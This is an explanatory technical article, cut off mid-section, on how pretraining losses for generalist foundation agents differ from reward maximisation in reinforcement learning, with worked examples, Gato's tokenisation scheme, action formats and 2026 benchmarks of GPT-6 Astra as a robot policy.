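# How pretraining objectives for generalist foundation agents differ from maximising return in reinforcement learning

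## What reinforcement learning maximises and how a foundation agent's objective differs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm or a language model that answers questions. In the classical set-up, a designer picks one task, defines a numerical reward for it, and trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as possible.

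Over the past few years, researchers have also built agents by training one large neural network on recordings from many tasks, usually to predict the next action or observation, and then adapting it to a particular job. The result is called a *foundation agent*, after the foundation models that developers pretrain on text and images and reuse for many purposes. This pretraining usually minimises prediction error rather than maximising reward, and a lower prediction error does not guarantee that the agent will do its job well.

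### The classical problem

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

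Agents often see less than the full state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door can come from many different places. In such cases the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, and it may need the whole history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ to choose a good action.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. In modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Running the policy produces a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards from start to finish. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

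$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

Murphy calculates that with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting slightly favours faster policies. With $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward counts.

The classical objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, write it together with the probability of each trajectory. With the randomness of rewards left out, the pair is

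$$\max_\pi J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\big[G(\tau)\big],\qquad p_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Most of the contrast with pretraining comes from the second formula, in which the average is taken over a distribution that depends on the policy. Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and therefore the data. The objective also contains no record of how a person or an earlier agent did the task, so any behaviour with a high return will do.

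Three further quantities help to say which behaviour is better than which. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

so a positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy does on average in that state. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, also states a fact about the optimum: every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. Maximising return never requires a mixture of behaviours in such a process. A model that learns to predict a mixed set of recordings ends up somewhere quite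 different.

### Trial and error, one task at a time

Since the agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance, it has to learn from samples. In the policy-gradient family of methods, it runs its current policy, records what happened, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network along

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big],$$

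where the average runs over the situations and actions that the policy itself produces, up to a constant factor. Actions with positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. Then the agent collects new data, because the old trajectories came from a policy that no longer exists, and repeats. A second family, which includes Q-learning, estimates $Q$ for the best policy and picks the action with the highest estimate. Both need exploration. An action that the agent never tries yields no information about its reward, so practitioners make the agent deviate from its current best guess now and then, for example by taking a random action a few per cent of the time.

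This procedure ties the agent to its task. The states, actions, transitions and reward are all part of the decision process, and a second video game has different screens, controls and scoring, so value estimates from the first game are of little use in it. Researchers have therefore usually started again with an untrained network for each task, and the computation adds up. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 7 GPU days of play to solve a single Atari game. Even work on multitask models has relied on this practice. *TD-MPC2* (2023), a method for continuous control, trained multitask models on 80 tasks using 545 million transitions recorded while training 240 separate single-task agents.

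The mathematics does not force anyone to work this way. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the return objective for a single policy across many environments $e$ and tasks $g$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{e,g}\Big[\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,g).$$

The policy now takes the task description $g$ as an input, and the reward depends on the task, so training on many tasks does not by itself distinguish a foundation agent from a reinforcement learner. In practice, though, training one agent on many tasks by reinforcement learning is difficult. According to *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), multi-task methods mostly rely on offline pretraining or fine-tuning instead of learning from scratch. IMPALA with PopArt, a 2019 method that trains one agent on many tasks by interaction, typically needs more than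 200 million frames. Nobody had reported a single agent that mastered a standard set of 26 Atari games from scratch through its own play within 100,000 to 300,000 environment steps.

Zhu adds reasons that apply especially outside games. Accurate simulators are hard to build for settings where objects touch and people interfere. A real robot breaks things while it explores, and nobody can reset a kitchen to exactly the same state a million times. Most of the experience already available to a generalist, such as video and human demonstrations, also comes without rewards.

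Zhu keeps expected reward across tasks as the goal and treats prediction as a means to it. I think the apparent disagreement in this literature over whether generalist agents "maximise reward" mostly disappears once we separate the quantity people want to be high from the loss that training minimises.

### The two-part objective of Liu and colleagues

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position: Foundation Agents as the Paradigm Shift for Decision Making* that traditional reinforcement learning focuses on maximising cumulative reward, while the objective for a foundation agent has two parts. The pretraining part addresses a unified representation of the variables in a decision process and a unified policy interface across tasks and domains. The task-specific part may enter during fine-tuning, and its losses come from existing control, planning and reinforcement learning algorithms.

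The two "unified" terms come from their definition of a foundation agent, which has three characteristics:

- A unified representation: states, actions, feedback signals (rewards or goals) and environment dynamics all take a common form.
- A unified policy interface: one model receives inputs and emits actions for every task, from robotics and games to healthcare.
- Interactive decision-making in physical and virtual worlds, which includes handling chance and uncertainty and, in some settings, other agents that compete or cooperate.

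This description of an objective is incomplete, and Liu and colleagues present it as part of a research agenda. They say that optimising a generalist policy still lacks a solid theoretical foundation, and they ask for a mathematical account of how pretraining shapes the later optimisation. A unified representation is also not a quantity that an optimiser can minimise, so in practice developers write every task's data in one format, minimise a prediction error over all of it, and hope that a useful shared representation emerges as a by-product.

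Their own small case study illustrates both parts. They pretrained a model of 25 million parameters on five simulated locomotion and balancing tasks and five Atari games, with the single objective of predicting the next action. The loss was squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. The recordings came from the training histories of reinforcement learning agents, so they included both clumsy and expert play. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one new locomotion task and on the game Pong, using a tenth of the recorded trajectories for each, and trained it to predict returns and rewards as well as actions. The study establishes only that the pipeline runs, because it offers pictures from a single training seed and no comparison with an agent trained from scratch. The fine-tuning also used recorded data, so the second part need not involve trial and error.

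Liu and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be necessary when the pretraining data contain a little near-expert behaviour and a lot of exploration, or when the pretraining objective differs significantly from that of the final task. Their example of the second case is reward-free pretraining followed by a task in which the agent has to maximise reward.

They distinguish foundation agents from language-model agents, which have a language model at their core and mainly handle linguistic or knowledge-based tasks. A foundation agent in their sense plans physical movement, optimises decisions and plays games, and may contain a language model as one component. Later papers use the term more broadly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, start from large language models and describe agents through brain-inspired modules such as memory, world modelling and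 emotion. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) applies the term to any agent whose core decisions come from a general-purpose foundation model, including a language model. The broader sense is more useful for comparing objectives, because a robot policy and a language model that calls tools go through much the same stages of training. Here, a foundation agent therefore means any broadly pretrained model that acts.

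### A general two-stage form

Suppose a developer has datasets $D_1,\dots,D_n$, each made up of pairs of an input $x$ and a target $y$. For a robot dataset, $x$ could be the history and an instruction, and $y$ the next action; for video, $x$ could be the frames so far and $y$ the next frame. The first stage minimises a weighted sum of prediction losses:

$$\theta_0=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

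The developer chooses the weights $w_i$. If every $y$ is an action from a demonstration, minimising the loss is *behaviour cloning*, supervised training to reproduce recorded actions. Some models use a different prediction error, such as the denoising loss of diffusion models, but the objective has the same structure.

The second stage starts from $\theta_0$ and turns to one task $k$. It takes one of two forms:

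$$\max_\theta\ J_k(\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The left-hand form is the classical return, often with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained policy. The right-hand form is imitation of the new task's demonstrations.

Current robotics projects often use both pretraining and reinforcement learning. *ACCRUE* (2026) starts with a model pretrained on large-scale robot data. For each new task, the researchers fine-tune the model on all the demonstrations gathered so far, then run reinforcement learning on that task with a reward given only for success. They evaluate the result by average return over all tasks so far. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) describes the second stage more generally, which it calls policy adaptation. The developer builds a dataset for the new tasks by running the base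 policy or selecting other data, labels each trajectory as a success or failure, and uses the labels to improve the policy.

### What changes between prediction and return

The first difference between the objectives is where their data comes from. $J$ is an average over trajectories that the current policy generates, while the pretraining loss is an average over a fixed dataset that somebody else generated. A reinforcement learner that drifts into an unusual situation therefore gets data about it, but a cloned policy doesn't. Zhu describes how a cloned policy's errors carry it into histories that the demonstrations barely cover, where it makes further errors. Offline reinforcement learning maximises return, but it also learns from a fixed dataset. According to Yang and colleagues, it differs from the foundation model approach because offline methods learn from task-specific data with rewards,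 while foundation models learn from diverse data without rewards and adapt to the task later.

Pretraining also removes the need for a reward. This saves work, because a reward function can be hard to write. Murphy gives the example of the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in the game Minecraft. A program often cannot tell from a single frame whether the player has done it, and MineDojo uses a separate model, trained on video and text, to supply the reward. A prediction loss can be computed from the recording alone, but it treats recorded mistakes and successes as equally good targets unless the developer filters, weights or labels them.

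With many tasks, the weights begin to matter in a way that has no close parallel in single-task learning. Write $\rho_i(x)$ for how often input $x$ occurs in dataset $i$, and $\mu_i(y\mid x)$ for how often target $y$ follows it there. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the minimum of the first-stage loss at

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(x)\,\mu_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(x)} .$$

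Suppose two robot datasets show the same cup on the same table equally often, but the operators always lift the cup in one and always push it in the other. If the lifting dataset has three times the weight of the pushing dataset and the input doesn't include an instruction, the best predictor assigns probability 3/4 to lifting. Including the instruction in $x$ removes the conflict, because the two datasets no longer share an input.

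The same formula shows how the optimum changes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, note that the log loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(\mu)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A perfect pretrained model therefore reproduces the data's mixture of good and bad behaviours in the recorded proportions, whereas a perfect reinforcement learner can choose a single best action in each state. Zhu concludes that, in practice, behaviour cloning depends on the quality and coverage of its demonstrations and has no explicit mechanism for improving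 on them.

Song and colleagues nonetheless argue that the boundary between the stages is not fundamental, and their derivation is short. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, let $p_\theta(x)$ be the model's success rate on prompt $x$, and let $\pi_\theta^+$ be the distribution of its successful answers. Failures contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so for a given prompt

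$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p_\theta(x)\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient for training the model on its own successes, with extra weight on prompts it already solves often. Reinforcement learning becomes one more data source in the weighted sum. In a controlled test on reasoning puzzles, a 124-million-parameter model trained on the mixed sources was more accurate than one trained in separate stages with the same total computation.

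The argument shows that the form of the loss is a poor way to distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning, but the two still have different optima. The pretraining target is fixed, while the reinforcement learning target changes with every update because the model keeps generating new answers and the reward selects among them. Reinforcement learning also still needs a source of reward.

### Two routes

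A small example allows objectives to be compared numerically. A driver chooses one of two routes for each trip, and the trip pays an amount that depends on the route. This is a Markov decision process with one state, two actions and one step, so discounting has no effect.

| Route | What a trip pays | Mean | Trips in the data | Recorded payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 3 | 80 | 12 on 20 trips, 0 on 60 trips |
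| B | 8 every time | 8 | 20 | 8 on 20 trips |

Route A is the worse route, but it is more common in the data and has the highest return on a single trip. The driver does nothing different on the trips with a return of 12, so those successes are pure luck.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses A. The expected return is

$$J(p)=3p+8(1-p)=8-5p,$$

which is highest at $p=0$. Maximising return always chooses B and earns 8. How often each route occurs in the data has no effect on this answer.

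A policy-gradient learner uses the advantages to learn to choose B. If it starts with $p=1/2$, its value is 5.5, so B has an advantage of $+2.5$ and A of $-2.5$, and the update moves probability towards B. A single trip can mislead it. When a trip by A pays 12, that is 6.5 above the learner's value and better than any trip by B, so an update from that trip alone would move probability towards A. The other three in four trips by A pay nothing, which is 5.5 below the value, and over many trials A's average advantage returns to $-2.5$. A model that trains only on the hundred recorded trips cannot take more trips to check. It distinguishes a lucky trip from a good route only if its objective averages the payoffs for each route.

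## Putting many tasks into one input and output format

The first-stage loss is summed over many datasets, so one network has to read every dataset's inputs and assign probabilities to every dataset's targets. Choosing a shared format is therefore part of choosing the objective. Single-task reinforcement learning doesn't need a shared format. A network that plays Atari games may have up to 18 outputs, one for each combination of joystick position and button, while a controller for a robot arm might output seven real numbers, and neither network can produce the other's actions.

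Returns are also hard to add up across tasks because their units differ. A perfect game of Pong scores 21 points, some other Atari games run to many thousands, and a robot task may pay 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A plain sum of returns would mostly measure performance on the high-scoring games. The log loss on a token has the same unit whatever the token stands for, which makes it much easier to mix tasks in one training run.

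### Gato, step by step

The best-known early attempt is Gato, the DeepMind model that Reed, Żołna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). It is a transformer, a network that here predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. It has 1.2 billion parameters, a size the researchers chose so that it could control a real robot in real time. Everything Gato reads or emits becomes part of one long sequence of tokens:

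- A standard tokeniser cuts text into pieces of words and gives each piece an integer from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small network turns each patch into a vector.
- Button presses and other discrete values become integers from 0 to 1,023. These overlap with the text range, so the model has to tell from context whether an integer is a button or part of a word.
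- Joint readings, torques and other continuous values become integers from 32,000 to 33,023.

Within each time step, the observation tokens come first, then a separator, then the action tokens. The model processes up to 1,024 tokens at once. To act, it generates an action's tokens one by one, and software converts them back into a torque or a button press. The environment then returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

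Suppose a joint reading is 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. (Readings outside that range first go through mu-law encoding, a logarithmic squeeze that keeps more detail near zero.) Gato divides the scale into 1,024 equal bins, so the token is

$$\Big\lfloor \tfrac{0.30+1}{2}\times 1024\Big\rfloor = 665,\qquad 32000+665=32665 .$$

If the decoder returns the middle of the bin, it gives 0.2998, and the error never exceeds half a bin, or about 0.00098. On a joint that turns 180 degrees either way, the maximum error is about 0.18 degrees, which shifts the position of a gripper by about 2.5 millimetres if it is 80 centimetres from the joint. This hardly matters for pushing a block, but it could matter for fitting a peg into a hole with a millimetre to spare. More training does not remove the error, because the tokens are too coarse to represent a finer action.

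Only some tokens count in the loss. With $s_l^{(b)}$ for token $l$ of sequence $b$, Gato minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_b\sum_l m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\big(s_l^{(b)}\mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\big),$$

where $m(b,l)$ is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore reads images and joint positions but never has to predict them.

The mask also affects how much each task counts in the loss. Suppose a video game frame takes 20 patches, followed by a separator and one button press. A thousand tokens of play then contribute about 45 terms to the loss, compared with a thousand terms for the same amount of text. A robot with 14 joints contributes 14 terms per step, while the game contributes one. The real weighting of tasks therefore depends on the tokeniser as well as the dataset weights $w_i$.

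Reed and colleagues set the datasets' sampling weights partly by hand. Training processed about 524 billion tokens (a million steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each). The main Atari dataset had 1.26 billion tokens and a weight of 9.5 per cent, so training went through it roughly 40 times. The largest dataset, of randomised simulated control tasks, had 791 billion tokens and a weight of 3 per cent, so training used only about a fiftieth of it.

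Many tasks within a domain look alike and use the same controls, so the input has to indicate which task the model should do. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from an episode in which the same source agent did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which often shows the finished task. In the control tests, the prompt was a successful demonstration.

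In the two-route example, identifying the task in the input can lower a cloned policy's return. In a second city, the routes could swap roles, so that A always returns 8 and B is the lottery with a mean of 3, with drivers there taking B on 80 trips out of 100. If the input leaves out the city, the pooled data contain each route equally often, and the cloned policy averages 5.5. A return maximiser cannot beat that, since any gain in one city is an equal loss in the other. If the input includes the city, the return maximiser gets 8 in both, but the cloned policy copies each city's drivers, takes the worse route four times in five, and averages 4.

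Gato learned from more skilled demonstrators than these drivers. Specialist reinforcement learning agents generated the recordings for its simulated tasks, and Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80 per cent of the expert's return. Gato's own loss contains no reward, but reward was used to train the specialists and select their episodes.

### Gato's results and interference between tasks

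Gato's count of 604 tasks matches 596 control tasks plus eight text and image datasets. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the task's expert scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks with a single set of weights. It scored above 80 on 35 of the 45 robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World benchmark, but above 90 on only three. On the hardest level of BabyAI, which tests instruction-following in a grid world, it scored 75 per cent, while the better of two published agents trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, scored 90 per cent. On Atari, it reached the average human score in 23 games, but the single-task agents that had produced its data outperformed it.

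Reed and colleagues also trained an agent on Atari alone, and it beat human scores in 44 games. The gap between 23 and 44 may come partly from *interference*, in which learning one task makes a shared network worse at another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of task $i$'s loss. After a small step of size $\eta$ that improves task $i$, the loss on task $j$ becomes

$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\, g_i^{\top}g_j .$$

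Training on one task also improves the other when their gradients point the same way, but undoes progress on it when the gradients' inner product is negative. For a sufficiently flexible model, naming the task in the input removes this conflict, as it did with the two cup datasets, so interference comes from limited capacity, limited training or ambiguous inputs. The Atari comparison does not show which of these applied, because Atari data also made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mixture.

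### Other ways to write an action

Developers have since tried several alternatives to one token per number. The table uses illustrative figures to show how each would represent one second of motion by an arm that needs seven numbers per step at 50 steps a second.

| Format | What the model emits for one second |
| --- | --- |
| One bin token per number (Gato) | 350 tokens, one after another |
| Numbers written as text | 350 numbers, each of one or more text tokens |
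| Learned action tokens | Perhaps a few dozen codes, which a decoder expands into motion |
| Continuous action module | The whole 50-by-7 array together, after several rounds of refinement |
| Padded vector for robots with up to 14 numbers | A 50-by-14 array, half of it unused |
| Tool call | One target position, with ordinary software planning the path |

Writing actions as text lets a developer reuse a pretrained model with almost no change to its structure. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how Google researchers did this with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. They further trained a model that already handled images and text on 130,000 robot demonstrations, teaching it to output the gripper's position and rotation as a sequence of numbers. RT-2 generalised fairly well, but its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, needed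 four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

Learned tokens shorten the sequence. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's successor to Gato for robot arms. It uses a separate network, trained first and then frozen, to compress each image into an 8-by-8 grid of codes from a fixed codebook. A learned action tokeniser similarly compresses a stretch of motion into a few codes. Its codebook may represent movements unlike those in its training data less accurately. A policy can therefore predict every code correctly and still move the arm wrongly, because its loss doesn't measure the compression error.

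A continuous action module outputs continuous values instead of bins. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6 3B*, a humanoid robot model, the module is trained with a loss called flow matching and refines random noise step by step into an action vector. This is fast enough for physical control. The π0 model from the company Physical Intelligence has 3.3 billion parameters and a module of this type, and *Understanding Robots* gives its delay as 73 milliseconds for a one-second chunk of actions. However, the developer has to balance this second kind of loss against the text loss. The module also makes it harder to compute the probability of an action, which policy-gradient methods need.

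Padding solves the narrower problem of robots having different numbers of joints. The developer defines one long vector, assigns its slots to joints, and ignores the slots a given robot doesn't use. The same slot may then mean a wrist on one robot and an elbow on another, so training on one can interfere with training on the other unless the input identifies the robot. A common alternative is to command the position of the gripper instead of the joints, since "ten centimetres to the left" means much the same for every arm. But Bousmalis and colleagues point out that two arms with the same seven-number action format still have different action distributions, because their mechanics differ.

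For software agents, the natural format is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. Searching the web, running a program and editing a file can all be written as tool calls, and a developer can add a tool by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the model. But the tool's designer decides how finely the agent can act, and every call requires a full round of computation by a large model.

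The same trade-off appears when a language model controls a robot through tools. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by the robotics evaluator Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave the same model tools that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. With these tools, it succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes, and the average processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

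### Transfer between robot bodies

Pooling data across robots is attractive because no single robot has much data. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), any one humanoid has orders of magnitude too little data for large-scale pretraining, but differences in bodies, sensors, joints and control modes complicate pooling.

RoboCat keeps Gato's tokens for joint readings and actions and lets their number vary from robot to robot. Bousmalis and colleagues trained it on simulated and real arms of two makes, with actions of five or seven numbers. They then fine-tuned it to control an arm of a third make, which was absent from pretraining and had a three-fingered hand and 14 numbers per action. Each new task took between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. RoboCat adapted to new tasks more efficiently as its training data became larger and more varied, as one would expect if experience on one task helps with another.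 However, each fine-tuned copy could get worse at the original tasks.

To combine the new skills in one model, the researchers let the fine-tuned copies practise on their own, then trained the next generalist on the old and new data together. They completed one successful round of this. The format also limits memory. RoboCat's window of 1,024 tokens holds only about three time steps, so it can't do a task that requires remembering something from ten seconds ago.

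Newer systems are meant to pick up a task from context, without fine-tuning. In August 2026 the start-ups Generalist and Skild showed robot models that could complete a task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's model, GEN-1.5, also removed a sheet of paper from a bowl before putting a block in it, although nobody had asked it to. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that the model's ability to generalise now comes from physical data as well as from the underlying language model. If so, pretraining on movement gives the model a prior over useful actions that text cannot supply. But Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, could also do the covered-bowl task, although it took seven minutes compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

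### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

Until mid-2026, general-purpose language models were poor at direct robot control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with interfaces ranging from raw motor commands to more abstract instructions. On LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm tasks, the best model succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time under direct control, compared with 86 per cent for a specialised model.

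OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a 95 per cent success rate on Robocurve's task of placing a block in a bowl, up from 5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for two-armed robots. At each turn the model received three camera views and the state of both arms, and had to call either a tool to move the grippers to target positions or a tool to give up. Ordinary software checked each target and planned the path, with no learned policy in between.

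Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.3 per cent. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same tools, so the interface alone does not explain Astra's result.

The average hides large differences between types of task. On open-ended tasks, such as picking the object that an instruction names, Astra succeeded 31 per cent of the time and DM0.5 only 2 per cent. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4 per cent of the time and DM0.5 almost 17 per cent. Astra built a block tower in 2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for the best specialised policy. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real hardware, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment.

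More time and preparation greatly raise the scores. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let Astra study each benchmark's demonstrations beforehand, write itself notes and reusable code, and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra then reached 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo, where the larger step budget alone roughly tripled its success. On four humanoid tasks at the normal step budget, the notes raised success from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent. The notes helped less as the test tasks differed more from the demonstrations. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found that a single demonstration, shown as images with gripper positions, lowered success from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent. The two results do not contradict each other, because the set-ups used different benchmarks and different amounts of material.

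The joint team compared action formats and found that Astra did worse when it had to command joint angles than when it commanded the gripper's position. This suggests that a general model makes better use of what it already knows when the format is close to how people describe space. The team also ran Astra on eight real robot configurations, from single arms to a humanoid, and found it good at tabletop grasping but unreliable with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

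Speed remains the main practical obstacle. In an NVIDIA simulation test described in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time under direct control but took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision. The specialised π0.5 responded within milliseconds but succeeded 28 per cent of the time. One answer is to combine the two types of model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that combining Astra with π0.5 gave 48 per cent success on a subset of RoboDojo. Over 50 task instances, the combination used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion for direct control.

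Newer models already perform better. On 25 November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a simulated humanoid test in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 46. The models wrote code for the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong notes that none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine.

The reason Astra improved so much is less clear. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, attributes the jump to pretraining on egocentric video, filmed from a person's own viewpoint, and teleoperation recordings, in which a person steers a robot remotely. If that is right, robot behaviour was part of the pretraining loss, and Astra is similar to RT-2 but much larger. OpenAI has not confirmed this in its launch documents. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)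 mentions only "diverse datasets", and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining in general terms.

OpenAI has confirmed the capability. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's researchers began the year expecting to build robot control on video models such as Sora, but then found that they could apply general models, including Astra, directly to robots. The company moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. That account is consistent with both Vedder's explanation and transfer from images, code and computer use. The benchmark scores don't show which explanation is right, because Zhang and colleagues rule out robot-specific fine-tuning for their evaluation but have no control over what OpenAI put into pretraining.

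## Choosing what the model learns to predict

Once every task shares a format, a developer still has to decide which parts of each recorded trajectory the model receives as input and which it predicts. Liu and colleagues list eleven losses for transformers that learn from trajectories. All are self-supervised, meaning the targets come from the trajectories themselves. They fall into four groups, and the basic loss in each needs no rewards.

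### Four kinds of prediction

Here $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is the trajectory before step $t$.

| Group | Basic loss | What the model must learn | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | $-\log p_\theta(a_t\mid\tau_{0:t-1},s_t)$ | What the demonstrator does in each situation | Observations and actions from demonstrators worth copying |
| Forward dynamics | $-\log p_\theta(s_t\mid\tau_{0:t-1})$ | How the world responds to actions | Observations and actions of any quality |
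| Inverse dynamics | $-\log p_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$ | Which action leads from one observation to the next | Observations and actions of any quality |
| Masked prediction | $-\log p_\theta(\text{hidden part of }\tau\mid\text{visible part of }\tau)$ | How any part of a trajectory depends on the rest | Whole trajectories |

Next-action prediction is behaviour cloning with the history as input. Several variants, covered in the next section, add another input such as a goal or a target return.

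A model trained to predict forward dynamics can learn from clumsy behaviour, since a dropped cup shows what happens when a gripper opens too early. In the two-route example, suppose the driver observes the payoff after each trip. A forward model then learns that route A gives 12 a quarter of the time and that B always gives 8. This is enough to choose B, but the model is trained only to predict, so a separate planner has to compare the routes. World models built from video use the same kind of prediction.

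An inverse dynamics model is given the result of an action and predicts the action. This is harder than it looks, because several actions can lead to the same endpoint, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, and those actions can involve different contact forces. The model therefore has to output a distribution over actions, or the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. An inverse model also cannot control a robot by itself, because it needs the next observation as input, and that observation doesn't exist yet when the robot has to move.

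A forward model can predict the future observation that an inverse model uses to choose an action. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) trains the two models separately and then combines them. Wrong predictions caused 62 per cent of the system's failures. In the other 38 per cent, the inverse model chose a wrong action, which can happen even when the prediction is accurate.

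Masked prediction hides random parts of a trajectory and trains the model to fill them in from what comes before and after. In the short trajectory $s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,s_3$, hiding only $a_1$ gives an inverse dynamics problem, while hiding everything after $s_1$ requires the model to predict both behaviour and its consequences. If only $s_1$ and $s_3$ are visible, the model has to find actions that lead from a start to a goal. Liu and colleagues describe a model trained this way that reached goals without fine-tuning, because its pretraining problem already resembled the final task.

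A model trained with masking may rely on later observations that it won't have when it acts. One variant therefore always hides the last item in the sequence, so that the model also learns to predict from the past alone. The same problem can occur in any network that trains on actions and future observations together. *Physical AI* recommends running the network with all training-only parts removed, to check that the policy uses only inputs that will be available on the robot.

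### Flow matching for continuous actions

The losses in the table require the model to assign a probability to its target. This is simple for tokens but harder for a chunk of continuous actions, such as 50 consecutive positions of seven joints. Squared error doesn't require a probability, but predicting the average action minimises it. If a robot has to go round a post, and half of the demonstrators steer left ($-1$) and half steer right ($+1$), the average is 0, which takes the robot into the post.

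Flow matching, the loss that trains GR00T N1.6 to refine noise into actions, can represent both ways round the post. Training repeats four steps:

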